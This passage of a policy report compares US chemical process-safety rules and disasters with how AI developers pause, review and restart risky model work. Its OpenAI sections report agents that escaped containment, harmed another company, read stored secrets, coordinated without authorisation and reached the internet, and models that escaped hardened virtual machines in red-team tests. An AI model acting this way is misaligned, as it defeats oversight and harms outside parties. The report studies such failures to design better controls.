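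For hazards of that size, the people who want to carry on should have to show that the chance of an accident is low enough. They usually control the equipment and the data, so they can investigate more cheaply than anyone else, and they gain most from continuing. For small hazards, whoever wants to stop should have to explain why, because a $2 million pause can't be worth it if the worst outcome is a $1 million loss.

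If this rule required proof that the whole model is safe, it would stop everything, because no one can prove that about a new AI model. A more practical rule would require a lab to explain only what caused the alarm and why the same cause can't lead to serious harm. On June 27, OpenAI's responders could explain what caused the alarm but apparently not why that cause couldn't lead to serious harm.

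The first pause can also be short. If stopping a test for 30 minutes costs $20,000 and gives staff enough time to identify a real danger, the pause is worth it for society even when the chance of a $500 million accident is only 0.004%. A firm that would bear only $100 million of that loss should still stop when the chance is 0.02%. Only the few alarms that staff still could not explain would then need a longer, more expensive pause.

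## Turning a finding into a completed action

A pause gives staff time to find out what is wrong, but someone still has to fix it. Since 1992, OSHA's Process Safety Management rule has required chemical plants to follow up each safety recommendation until they have carried it out or recorded why they won't. In 2026 OpenAI began to write rules with a similar purpose, and the history of the OSHA rule suggests where they could fail.

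### What the PSM rule requires after a finding

The rule sets somewhat different duties for hazard analyses, incident investigations and audits. The table summarises *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, from the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations.

| The employer must | Hazard analysis | Incident investigation | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the work | Before a new plant starts, with an update at least every five years | Starting within 48 hours | At least every three years |
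| Respond to findings | Address them promptly and resolve them in a timely manner | Address and resolve them promptly | Decide on a response promptly |
| Document | The resolution and the planned actions | The resolution and the corrective actions | The response and the correction of each deficiency |
| Write a schedule | Yes | No | No |
| Tell workers | Yes, if the recommendations or actions may affect them | Yes, if the findings are relevant to their jobs | No, but they have a right to see the report |
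| Keep the records | For the life of the process | For five years | Until two newer audits replace them |

If a hazard analysis team finds that a reactor's emergency vent is too small, the employer has to decide what to do, write it down, set a date, tell the operators and maintenance staff, and finish the work as soon as possible. At a plant covered by the rule, OSHA can cite an employer for skipping any of these steps, even if nobody has been hurt. If an inspector had looked, it would have been easy to catch the company in Louisville that left the boxes for the action and the completion date empty.

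The weakest part is the deadline, because "promptly" and "as soon as possible" can mean almost anything. OSHA's instructions to its inspectors, which Alaska's workplace safety agency adopted in full (AKOSH, 2024), are more specific. OSHA expects employers to complete most actions from a hazard analysis within one to two years. If the work requires a shutdown, the employer may wait for the next regularly scheduled one. But the employer sets that schedule, so an inspector who thinks it is too slow has to argue that it is.

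The rule on keeping audits also makes it harder to spot a recurring finding. A plant with audits in 2020, 2023 and 2026 may throw away the first report once it has the third. If all three contained the same finding, an inspector in 2027 might see only two of the reports.

### Grounds for declining a recommendation

An employer does not have to accept every recommendation. OSHA also treats one as resolved if the employer changes it or justifiably declines it. According to the instructions that AKOSH adopted, the employer should decline in writing and have adequate evidence for at least one of four grounds:

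- The analysis behind the recommendation got important facts wrong.
- Neither the employer's workers nor its contractors' workers need the measure for their health and safety.
- Another measure would provide enough protection.
- The recommendation is infeasible.

The employer should also tell the hazard analysis team, which may then recommend something else. OSHA's instructions are not a regulation, so an employer that ignores the list has not necessarily broken the law. The list is still useful because an employer that follows it has to support a refusal with a factual claim that someone else can check.

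Although Morton's 1989 response to its Hounslow researchers predates the rule, it shows how such a check might work. The U.S. staff in effect relied on the third ground, but a reviewer who asked for evidence about the worst case would have found evidence only from ordinary batches.

OpenAI's executives reportedly cited the release schedule in their reply to the two worried employees, but that reason fits none of the four grounds. A late release is a cost, which is not one of the grounds. An employer who considers a recommendation too expensive must find a cheaper measure that works or show that the recommendation is infeasible.

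AI developers should not copy the second ground as it stands, because it covers only workers. Most of the people injured at T2 Laboratories worked for neighbouring businesses, and OpenAI's escaped agents harmed another company. A version for AI would have to depend on whether a recommendation is necessary to protect anyone.

### Points where work may not proceed

A plant can usually keep running while it works through its recommendations. AKOSH's text gives the example of two processes so close together that a fire in one could spread to the other, at a site with no room to separate them. OSHA does not require a shutdown. The employer could instead install gas detectors linked to a water-spray system, store less material and move non-essential staff elsewhere.

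The rule is stricter about equipment operating outside its acceptable limits. The employer must either correct the fault before using the equipment again or show that it is safe to use in the meantime, perhaps at a lower pressure. This puts the burden of proof on the party that wants to keep operating.

Two other parts of the rule apply before work begins. Under management of change, the employer's procedures must address five matters before any change except a like-for-like replacement:

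- the technical reason for the change
- its effect on safety and health
- any new operating instructions
- how long the change will last
- who must authorise it

The employer must also train the affected workers before start-up. If Morton had followed such a procedure in 1996, someone would have had to consider the effect of larger vessels on safety before the first larger batch.

The second is the pre-startup safety review, which applies to new plants and to changes that alter a plant's safety information. Even connecting a spare pump beside an existing one requires a review, because it changes the piping diagrams. Before hazardous chemicals enter the process, the employer must confirm that the equipment matches its design, adequate procedures are in place and the operators have completed their training. At a new plant, the employer must also have resolved or implemented every recommendation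 from the hazard analysis.

That last requirement changes a manager's incentives. Suppose a larger vent costs $500,000 and a plant earns $50,000 a day. Before start-up, each day without the vent costs the company $50,000, so the manager will want it quickly. Once the plant is running, installing the vent might take a ten-day shutdown and bring the total cost to $1 million, so delay saves money, at least until there is an accident.

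Even so, the employer carries out the review itself and decides how strict it is, since "resolved" includes "justifiably declined." Plants covered by the rule do not have to register with OSHA, so the agency may not know that a plant exists, let alone that it is about to start. Nobody outside the company has to approve a start-up, though OSHA can punish a bad one afterwards.

The rule's emergency requirements come closer to a binding action. Written operating procedures must state the conditions that require an emergency shutdown and assign responsibility for the shutdown to qualified operators. The procedures therefore define a trigger and a responsible person, and OSHA enforces the requirement.

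### BP Texas City, 2005

On March 23, 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a distillation tower while restarting a unit after maintenance. Flammable liquid shot out of a vent stack and ignited. The explosions and fires killed 15 people, all in or near office trailers, and injured another 180. The stack stood on a blowdown drum, a vessel that collects liquid released in an emergency, and the stack opened straight into the air. A flare, which burns off escaping vapour, would have been much safer.

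The CSB's investigation found that the refinery had missed several opportunities to install one.

| Year | Opportunity | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | OSHA cited a similar drum and stack at the refinery as unsafe | OSHA withdrew the citation in a settlement, and Amoco, the owner at the time, did not connect the drum to a flare |
| 1997 | Amoco replaced the drum and stack that later failed; its own standards called for a flare in a major modification | Amoco installed similar equipment without a flare |
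| 2002 | BP engineers proposed connecting the drum to a flare | BP chose a cheaper option |

The investigators also counted eight earlier serious releases from the same stack, none of which Amoco or BP had investigated.

BP's audits had found the wider problem. A 2003 audit found many overdue action items at Texas City. A 2004 review of 35 BP business units, including the refinery, found widespread tolerance of people breaking basic safety rules. The CSB described a "check the box" mentality, in which staff signed off on requirements they had not met.

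The gates failed too. BP's policy required a pre-startup safety review, but nobody did one. A review should have cleared non-essential people from the area, and might have stopped the restart, since staff had already reported faults in the tower's level instruments. People had also moved into one of the trailers before BP finished the management-of-change review for it.

OSHA was involved at Texas City as early as 1992 but did not pursue the matter. After the explosion, it fined BP more than $21 million in 2005, and BP agreed to correct the hazards. In 2009 OSHA proposed another $87 million in penalties, about $57 million of it for hazards that it said BP had still not corrected. BP disputed this, then agreed in 2010 to pay about $50 million. So a regulator can check whether a company has done what it promised and fine it if it hasn't, but OSHA did so only after 15 people had died.

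### Chevron Richmond, 2012

At Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, the warnings came from staff who inspected pipes and studied corrosion. On August 6, 2012, a corroded pipe burst and released a cloud of hot hydrocarbon vapour, which engulfed 19 workers and then caught fire. All 19 survived. About 15,000 people from the surrounding area sought medical treatment.

The cause was sulfidation, in which sulfur compounds in hot oil corrode steel. The CSB found that over the previous ten years a few employees who understood the problem had made at least six recommendations to inspect the piping more thoroughly or replace it with a more resistant alloy. Management did not effectively carry them out.

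- In 2002 an inspection found that the section that later burst had already lost about a third of its wall thickness. Nobody entered the reading in the inspection database.
- In January 2007 sulfidation caused another pipe in the same unit to fail, and there was a fire. Chevron installed better steel, but only where that pipe had failed.
- In 2009 Chevron's corrosion experts advised its refineries to inspect every component of the carbon-steel piping most at risk. Richmond did not do this on the line that burst.
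- In late 2011, during a maintenance shutdown, the refinery replaced a wider section of the same line because it had become thin. It left the narrower section in service.

The PSM rule's requirement for a written schedule might not have helped, because it applies to recommendations from a hazard analysis team. An inspector's recommendation falls under the rule's equipment provisions, which require the employer to correct faults outside acceptable limits. But if a plant loses a measurement or never takes one, its staff may not know that a pipe is outside its limits. A company could close this gap by tracking all safety recommendations, whoever makes them, in one system.

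On the day of the accident, staff found the leak more than two hours before the pipe burst. They kept the unit running while they removed insulation from the pipe and tried to locate the damage. Chevron employees already had the authority to stop unsafe work, but nobody shut the unit down. The CSB has since recommended that regulators require employers to give workers this authority, according to ISHN's *CSB recommendations to ensure process safety* (2018). The Richmond accident suggests that permission to stop is not enough if using it means interrupting a large refinery on one's own judgement. A rule requiring a shutdown for any leak of unknown cause would have spared the staff that decision.

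ISHN also lists third-party audits among the CSB's proposals. The PSM rule requires only that an auditor know the process, so an employee can audit the employer. An independent auditor might have pressed harder on the overdue items at Texas City, but BP's own auditors did find them, and the difficulty was getting managers to act.

A site can have a good completion rate and still be dangerous. Suppose a plant has 100 open recommendations. Ninety-five are cheap, and each would lower the yearly chance of a major accident by 0.001 percentage points. The other five require a shutdown, and each would lower it by 0.1 percentage points. Managers who complete only the 95 cheap ones can report 95% completion, but they have achieved only about 16% of the risk reduction that all 100 would bring. A board would learn much more from a list of the oldest and most serious open items.

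### Stopping a run at OpenAI

OpenAI's new rules apply to a much faster process. In its August technical report on the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI promised to define which behaviours staff must escalate and how to respond at each level of severity. Examples of these behaviours include attempts to bypass a security boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. Both had occurred by the end of May, so such a rule would have covered the first sighting of the message board.

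The company also promised to clarify who may pause or end an activity, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart. In August, these clarifications and a central tool for halting evaluations were still at the planning stage.

The 30-minute rule was already in use. If monitoring finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it sends an urgent alert to the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says these teams are "expected to pause the activity" unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. The rule puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to continue and, unlike Chevron's stop-work authority, specifies what staff should do when they are unsure.

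This monitoring covers evaluations and reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) whenever they involve tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. On August 7, OpenAI determined that a newer model, Astra, might have critical hacking ability, and it extended the monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

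On July 19, the agents read OpenAI's stored secrets two hours and 40 minutes after the first alert. If that alert had counted as severe, the rule would have required a pause more than two hours earlier.

The June 27 case is less clear. The responders knew the alert was accurate and had traced it to an evaluation. They would have had to pause the run if "false positive" means only that the suspicious activity never happened, but they could have let it continue, as they did, if the term also covers real activity from an approved test. OpenAI could remove the ambiguity by requiring a pause whenever an agent has crossed a boundary, whatever its task.

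The rule also assigns the duty to three teams, so each could wait for another to act. OpenAI said in August that it was working on a system to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answered the alert. That system would not resolve a disagreement among teams that did answer, so one person on each shift needs the final say.

Some of the promised tools arrived within three months. On November 9, OpenAI announced Control Room on its *Safety* news page, describing it as a new way to track and stop AI workloads. By November 18, when staff ordered a research job to stop, the model's output would end within 35 seconds, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Training now runs without an internet connection, and the job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway.

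The 35-second limit starts when someone gives the order. On July 19 responders took more than five hours to reach that point, so a faster switch alone would have made little difference. The automatic stop is more valuable because nobody has to decide to use it. But it applies to only one kind of event, and agents can do damage inside a company's network without reaching the internet.

### Restarting and moving to wider use

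After the breach, OpenAI restarted work much more carefully than it had on July 7, when it resumed cyber evaluations after two days of repairs. It paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then examined each type of work separately before letting it resume. On August 18, a significant number of these runs were still paused because they had not yet met the new security standard. OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and was holding back its largest planned run.

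This resembles a pre-startup safety review, except that OpenAI also used its strongest models to attack the new containment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between isolated tasks. Searching for unknown weaknesses before a restart is better than closing only the known ones, as OpenAI did in July, but a failed attack doesn't prove that a stronger model would also fail.

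OpenAI soon had a chance to apply the new approach. From September 20 to October 1, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. In June, similar behaviour had not stopped any evaluations. The September pause is the best evidence so far that the breach changed what OpenAI does as well as what it writes. However, the company was under intense public scrutiny at the time, and Texas City shows how overdue actions can pile up in quieter years.

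OpenAI now also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by its own staff, and another before release. The first review matters because staff may give a model access to valuable systems long before release. But neither review would have prevented the Hugging Face breach, which happened while the main model involved was still in research and OpenAI had no plans to release it.

A check on training itself would come early enough. On September 28, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run." Its goal was full safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that the work is safe enough. It was still writing the framework then, but had introduced safety cases by November. The word "continuing" matters because a model's abilities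 change during training, and an argument that was sound at the start may not hold a month later. Staff may treat the document as another box to check, as people did with safety paperwork at Texas City. A reviewer with the power to reject it would help prevent that.

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, an internal group of leaders recommends safeguards, and top management can approve or reject its recommendations. A board committee oversees those decisions. OpenAI could borrow from OSHA and let management reject a recommendation only in writing, with evidence for one of a short list of reasons, so that the board committee would have a specific claim to examine.

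### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

*All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) describes the nearest equivalents at OpenAI's rivals Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which involve escalating to senior bodies. When a Google DeepMind model reaches an alert threshold, governance bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council review and approve the response plan. Anthropic's plan includes taking high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees that elects most of the board.

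These provisions are clearer about who decides than OpenAI's promise to work out decision rights. But as quoted there, neither sets a time limit, and a council is poorly suited to stopping an agent moving through a network at night. A developer needs an on-call person who can stop the run at once, and a senior body that decides later whether it may restart.

### Who can enforce these rules

The table applies the four tests of a binding action to the rules that are specific enough to assess.

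| Rule | Trigger | Who must act | Deadline | Outside enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSM: recommendation at a running plant | A hazard analysis team's recommendation | The employer | The employer's own schedule, usually within two years | OSHA |
| PSM: start-up of a new plant | Bringing in hazardous chemicals | The employer | Before start-up | OSHA |
| OpenAI: severe alert | A likely violation of a critical security boundary | Three teams | 30 minutes | None for this rule |
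| OpenAI: automatic stop | Monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet | Nobody, because the system stops the job | Immediate | None for this rule |

OpenAI's rules have clearer triggers and far shorter deadlines than OSHA's, but OpenAI can change them or make an exception at any time. The board committee is a better enforcer than the chief executive because it is independent of management, but it is still part of the organisation that benefits from a launch. A customer, a neighbour or a company in Hugging Face's position has no evident way to make OpenAI pause after 30 minutes.

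Regulators have more power over OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union, than over its Preparedness Framework. The Preparedness Framework covers OpenAI's own approach, including practices that go further than the law requires, and OpenAI said in August that it would add the new safeguards there. If the 30-minute rule appears only in that framework, a regulator would have difficulty enforcing it.

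Moving the rule into the legal document could make it easier to enforce, but OpenAI would then have a reason to write a weaker version and to do only what the document required, as the company in Louisville did.

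## Why US reactive-chemical rules lagged the evidence

OSHA can enforce the follow-up duties in its Process Safety Management rule only at plants the rule covers. Half of the incidents in the CSB's 2002 study involved chemicals the rule does not cover. Labour unions pointed out this gap in 1995, and OSHA still has not closed it.

### From Bhopal to the 1992 rule

In December 1984, water got into a storage tank at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and reacted with the methyl isocyanate inside. About 40 tonnes of the toxic chemical escaped. An estimated 2,000 people died within a short time, according to the CSB. OSHA worried that something similar could happen in the United States, and its investigations in the mid-1980s suggested that existing standards were not enough.

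OSHA published a draft of the PSM rule in 1990. The same year, Congress passed the Clean Air Act Amendments, which required OSHA to issue a chemical safety standard covering a list of highly hazardous chemicals. The list had to include "toxic, flammable, highly reactive, and explosive substances." OSHA issued the final rule in 1992.

Congress also told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to write a companion rule to protect the public, now called the Risk Management Program, and to consider reactivity among other factors. But EPA's 1994 list included chemicals only for being toxic or flammable. The agency said it lacked the technical information to define a reactive substance.

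### A list drawn from a fire rating

OSHA chose the reactive chemicals on its list from a National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) table that rates how unstable substances are, from 0 to 4, to help firefighters judge what they are approaching. It took those rated 3 or 4 in the 1975 edition. These chemicals can explode on their own, although those rated 3 need a strong trigger or heating in a confined space. Only 38 of the 137 entries on OSHA's list are there because of these ratings. A plant must follow the rule if it has more than a set quantity of a listed chemical, or at least 10,000 pounds of flammable liquid or gas in one place.

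A manager can check such a list in minutes, without a laboratory. But an NFPA rating describes one substance in storage, and doesn't cover what happens when a plant heats the substance or mixes it with anything except water. The table also covered only 325 chemicals, and NFPA told the CSB that the ratings were not a sufficient basis for a regulatory list. Only about 10% of the CSB's 167 incidents involved chemicals rated 3 or 4, while nearly 60% involved chemicals rated 0 or not rated at all.

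The explosion at Napp Technologies in Lodi, New Jersey, shows that a dangerous process could fall outside the rule. On April 21, 1995, Napp was blending aluminium powder with sodium hydrosulfite under contract, to make a product used to recover gold. Both ingredients react with water, which got into the blender, probably because of a mechanical failure. Operators noticed heat and a foul smell, and the mixture ignited while workers were emptying the blender. Five employees died, about 300 residents had to leave their homes, and the property damage was more than $20 million.

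| Material at Napp | Instability rating | On OSHA's list? |
|---|---|---|
| Aluminium powder | 1 | No |
| Sodium hydrosulfite | 2 | No |
| The blended product | None from NFPA; 3 on the customer's safety data sheet | No |

No quantity of these materials would have brought Napp's process under the rule. Yet the blend had a rating of 3 on the customer's data sheet, high enough for OSHA to have considered it in 1992 if it had been a single substance in NFPA's table.

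Coverage by the rule would not have guaranteed safety, since Morton carried out a process hazard analysis and still missed the danger of a runaway reaction. Morton later argued successfully that the rule did not cover its process, according to a local union president quoted by the Center for Public Integrity (2002), an investigative news organisation.

### Attempts to widen the rule

After the Napp explosion, six unions petitioned OSHA for an emergency revision. They later asked it to consider adding the chemicals that NFPA rated 1 or 2. Adding them would have helped at Napp, but even a list of every chemical rated 1 to 4 would have covered less than half of the chemicals involved in the CSB's 167 incidents.

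In February 1996, two trade groups, the Chemical Manufacturers Association and the American Petroleum Institute, wrote to OSHA to oppose any revision. They argued that a wider rule would cost much more for little benefit and that small businesses would bear a large share of the cost. OSHA did not make the emergency change.

In October 1997, OSHA and EPA published a joint report on Napp that recommended reviewing both agencies' lists. OSHA drafted an advance notice, a request for comments before an agency proposes a rule. According to the CSB, the draft suggested adding chemicals rated 2, along with those rated 3 or 4 that OSHA had left out in 1992. One of these was ammonium nitrate, a common fertiliser. OSHA never issued the notice.

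The Center for Public Integrity obtained a copy, which included results from an unpublished study that OSHA had commissioned. Researchers had linked 44 reactive chemicals outside the rule to 408 workplace accidents from 1992 to 1997, in which 66 people died. That is 11 deaths a year, about twice the rate in the CSB's study. The two studies covered different periods and used different definitions, so the figures don't show that accidents were becoming more common. But OSHA had its own evidence before the CSB published anything.

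In May 2001, OSHA (2001) said in its regulatory agenda that it would publish the notice in November. The entry listed no legal deadline. OSHA withdrew the plan on September 24, citing "resource constraints and other priorities."

A spokesperson told the Center that the new administration wanted more realistic goals and that OSHA was "unaware of any industry objections" to the proposal. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the 1996 letter, which the trade groups had sent to OSHA. The Center also found that a congressional staffer had given White House budget officials a list of 57 regulations that business groups considered too burdensome, including the existing PSM programme. This is good evidence that industry wanted less regulation, but it doesn't prove that lobbying caused the withdrawal. The shortage of resources may have been real, although the administration's next budget proposed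 to cut another 83 jobs at OSHA.

In 2002, the CSB recommended that OSHA use objective criteria to cover dangerous combinations and process conditions, rather than just lengthen its list of chemicals. It also wanted OSHA to require every process hazard analysis to evaluate reactive hazards explicitly. Congress had given OSHA 180 days to answer CSB recommendations, but EHS Today's *OSHA Misses Reactive Chemical Deadline* reported that OSHA had not replied by the following April. According to ISHN, CSB chair Carolyn Merritt later wrote that the board was "disappointed" that OSHA had given no date for a decision.

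In November 2003, OSHA also declined to start recording reactive incidents. It began collecting such data only after 2013, and the CSB closed its recommendation to do so as acceptably completed in 2021, according to the CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary*.

Another disaster revived the main proposal. In April 2013, ammonium nitrate exploded at a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, killing 15 people, and that August President Obama ordered OSHA to identify ways to modernise the PSM rule. OSHA requested information from the public in December 2013, convened a small-business panel in 2016 and held a public meeting in 2022, according to its *Process Safety Management Rulemaking*, but it had yet to propose a rule.

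Adding ammonium nitrate to the list might not have been enough to bring the depot under the rule. The site also stored 34,000 pounds of ammonia, a listed chemical, which was more than three times the quantity that triggers the rule. But the rule still didn't cover the site because of how OSHA interpreted an exemption for retail facilities.

In comments to OSHA that November, the CSB (2022) called the request to cover reactive hazards its "oldest open recommendation" to the agency. It listed 11 reactive incidents it had investigated since the 2002 study, which killed 28 people, more than half of them at West. The CSB did not say how many of the 11 processes were outside the rule, so 28 is not an estimate of the deaths a wider rule would have prevented.

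The 1990 law was the only one of these pressures that obliged OSHA to issue a rule. OSHA was free to stop at a study, a reply or a meeting in response to the petition, the joint report, the CSB's recommendation and the president's order.

### Where the federal rules stand in late 2026

In September 2025, OSHA moved the PSM revision to the "long-term actions" section of its regulatory agenda, according to J. J. Keller's *OSHA releases long-awaited Spring 2025 regulatory agenda* (2025). The revision was still there in 2026. According to Orr & Reno's *OSHA Regulatory Agenda 2026*, the label means OSHA expects to take no new regulatory action on the item within 12 months.

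In February, EPA (2026) proposed to bring its Risk Management Program back into line with PSM and to remove burdens where no "specific data" show that the current standards prevent accidental releases. It planned to issue the final rule in late 2026, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *RMP Rulemaking Redux*. Matching PSM would not extend the program to reactive mixtures, because PSM doesn't cover them either.

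### New Jersey's rule

New Jersey, where the Napp and Morton explosions happened, had passed its own accident-prevention law, the Toxic Catastrophe Prevention Act, in 1986. In 2003 it added reactive hazards to the programme under that law. The New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection's *Toxic Catastrophe Prevention Act Program* (2003) explains the change and notes that OSHA had planned to address the same problem but dropped the plan for lack of resources.

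One part of the state's rule is a conventional list of unstable substances, each with a threshold quantity. The department treated each substance as an equivalent amount of TNT and estimated how much could cause a dangerous blast at a property line 100 metres away. That was the median distance at plants in its programme, so about half of the processes were closer to the boundary. Unions asked for a shorter distance at those sites, but the department wanted one figure for everyone.

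The second part covers mixtures. According to the New Jersey Administrative Code's *Extraordinarily hazardous substance list*, a process falls under it when all of these are true:

- The company intentionally mixes substances in a process vessel, and they can react and give off heat.
- An ingredient, product or by-product contains a listed functional group, a cluster of atoms that can make a molecule prone to violent reactions.
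- The reaction releases at least 100 calories per gram of mixture.
- The quantity reaches a threshold, which is lower for reactions that release more heat.

Many organic liquids need about half a calorie to warm one gram by 1 °C. If no heat escaped, a reaction at the 100-calorie limit would therefore warm such a mixture by about 200 °C.

Companies must leave out solvents that take no part in the reaction when they calculate heat per gram, so they cannot use them to get under the limit. Suppose a batch contains 600 kilograms of reacting chemicals and 400 kilograms of solvent, and it releases 72 million calories. That is 72 calories per gram of the whole batch, but 120 per gram of the reacting chemicals, so the batch exceeds the limit. A company that plans to add an ingredient gradually must also calculate the heat as if all the ingredients were added at once, which is how the operators at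 Dalton added them.

Under New Jersey's rule, a company can find the heat of reaction by running a laboratory test, searching the literature or doing engineering calculations. It must consider temperatures up to 400 °C, or up to the highest the vessel could reach if that is lower. A laboratory test over that range might well have revealed the violent second reaction at T2 Laboratories. But a literature search would also have satisfied this part of the rule, and at T2 it would probably have found nothing.

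The state's rule for mixtures also excludes accidental mixing. It would not have applied at Whitehall, where a driver unloaded a chemical into the wrong tank. The separate list of unstable substances might still cover some chemicals involved in such accidents.

The department expected the change to bring in about 40 facilities, which had until September 30, 2004, to comply. There is little evidence about the results. The New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection (2022) reviewed reports that facilities had filed from 2016 to mid-2021 on ways to make their processes safer. About 40% of the facilities had found further options they could put into practice, even though most had done at least one such review before. None had stopped using a listed substance as a direct result. These figures cover the whole programme, so they don't show how well its rules on reactive chemicals work.

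Accident counts might not show whether New Jersey's rule works either. Suppose the state would normally have one in 20 of the country's serious reactive incidents. At the rate in the CSB's study, that would be about eight in 20 years. Cutting that to four would be a great success, but even if the rule did nothing, there would be about a 10% chance of four or fewer.

### The arguments against a wider rule

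Companies in New Jersey complained that the state had grossly underestimated the cost of compliance. The department replied that many participants in its working group had said owners already knew their own chemistry. Both claims can be true of different companies, since compliance is mainly paperwork for those that have already tested their reactions, while those that haven't, and most need the tests, must pay for them.

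OSHA's unpublished study allows a rough check on the trade groups' claim that the benefits would be small. If a national rule prevented a quarter of the 11 deaths a year, and each life counted as $10 million, the benefit would be $27.5 million a year. If New Jersey's 40 facilities were a twentieth of the national total, and compliance cost each plant $50,000 a year, 800 plants would pay $40 million a year. That exceeds the value of the lives saved, but preventing injuries and property damage could easily make up the difference. The estimate shows that nobody could dismiss the benefits without better data, though it relies on too many guesses to show that the rule is worthwhile.

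Industry's most common technical objection was that chemicals can combine in too many ways to regulate. Dennis Hendershot, a safety expert at the chemical company Rohm and Haas, spoke of an "almost infinite list of combinations." He was right that a longer list would not solve the problem, but a rule can instead set a limit for the heat that any combination releases. According to EHS Today's *Process Safety*, CSB board member Irv Rosenthal said in 2001 that criticising lists was easy and finding "a practical alternative" was much harder. New Jersey had adopted such an alternative by 2003.

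Industry representatives also objected to New Jersey's approach, warning EPA that the calculations were complicated and would burden small businesses, according to PFFC's *EPA Considering NJ Model for Regulating Reactive Chemicals*. The concern is fair, but a reaction is no safer at a small company, as T2 showed. EPA also argues that the Clean Air Act requires it to list specific substances, so it might need Congress to change the law. OSHA cannot make that argument, because its rule already covers flammable liquids and gases as a class.

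Some people preferred voluntary programmes to a new rule. In 2002 the CSB found that none of the industry programmes had specific requirements for reactive hazards. The main one, Responsible Care, made outside audits optional. The chemical distributors' association required them and expelled 20 companies in three years for not complying, but an expelled company could presumably stay in business.

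Voluntary work had one clear success in 2003, when the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry-backed group, published guidance on reactive hazards that the CSB judged better than what it had asked for. But the CSB's proposal for a public database of test results failed. The government's standards institute cited legal and financial obstacles, and by 2014 two trade associations had not carried out their part of the proposal.

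Serious accidents are so rare that even a very effective rule could take decades to show a clear result. This is a problem for EPA's demand for specific data, as it is for the accident counts in New Jersey. Regulators could learn sooner by checking whether plants had tested their reactions and fitted vents of the right size.

### List, measured property or general duty

The United States also has a broader legal duty that does not depend on a list or a measurement. Under OSHA's general duty clause, employers must keep workplaces free of "recognized hazards" that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. To penalise an employer, OSHA must show that:

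- a hazard existed
- the employer or its industry recognised it
- it was likely to kill or seriously harm someone
- there was a feasible way to remove or reduce it

Recognition of a reactive chemical hazard is often hard to prove. OSHA told the CSB in 2001 that it had found no industry consensus standard that would help prove it. Morton's internal memos would have been useful evidence, but a company that never tests its reactions has none. EPA has its own general duty clause, which doesn't depend on industry standards and lets the agency issue orders before an accident. By 2002, EPA had used that power only once for a reactive hazard.

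| Trigger | How a company learns that it is covered | Would it have covered Napp? | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of substances | It looks up each chemical | No | Mixtures, process conditions and new chemicals |
| Measured property | It tests or calculates, then compares the result with a limit | Possibly, if the test included water | Accidental mixing and anything else the test leaves out |
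| General duty | It judges its own hazards | Yes, if OSHA could prove that someone recognised the hazard | Hazards that nobody has recognised |

A measured property is the best main trigger for rules on reactive hazards because it covers a new mixture as soon as a company makes it, and an inspector can repeat the measurement. A short list is still useful for well-known dangerous substances, and a general duty can cover accidental mixing. AI laws involve a similar choice, but a measure such as the computing power used to train a model may become outdated much faster than a limit on heat.

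Any list or numerical limit needs a practical way to change it. OSHA's list still depends on ratings from 1975, partly because adding one chemical requires the same lengthy process as rewriting other parts of the rule. The CSB has asked OSHA to create a simpler procedure like EPA's, which lets people petition to change its list.

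## What company safety frameworks require

AI developers choose their own capability thresholds, run most of the tests themselves and decide what to do about a bad result, whereas OSHA chose one list of hazardous chemicals for every plant in the country. METR introduced the idea of a safety framework for AI developers in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published one. Under the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks, people inside the company make the final decision.

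### From a test result to a decision

Suppose tests show that a new model is good at helping novices with the steps of making a biological weapon. At Google DeepMind, testers would compare the result with an alert threshold, set low enough to warn the company before a model reaches the dangerous level. Under the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), experts then assess how close the model is to that level. The company usually responds by building and testing safeguards, and it also makes a safety case if the model has reached the level. If the experts think the model is still far from the level and the risk is acceptable, the company may adjust the alert threshold instead.

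Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a group of internal safety leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. The group judges how much risk would remain and advises top management. A model that reaches the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

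Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on all its public models every three to six months. Internal experts draft the report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. If Anthropic releases a much more capable model between reports, it must publish a separate analysis.

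| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Who assesses the result | Internal experts | Internal testers, then the Safety Advisory Group | Internal experts, with outsiders as needed |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Top management | "The appropriate governance function" |
| Role of the board | Hears of the decision afterwards, along with the Long-Term Benefit Trust | A committee oversees decisions | None stated for individual models |
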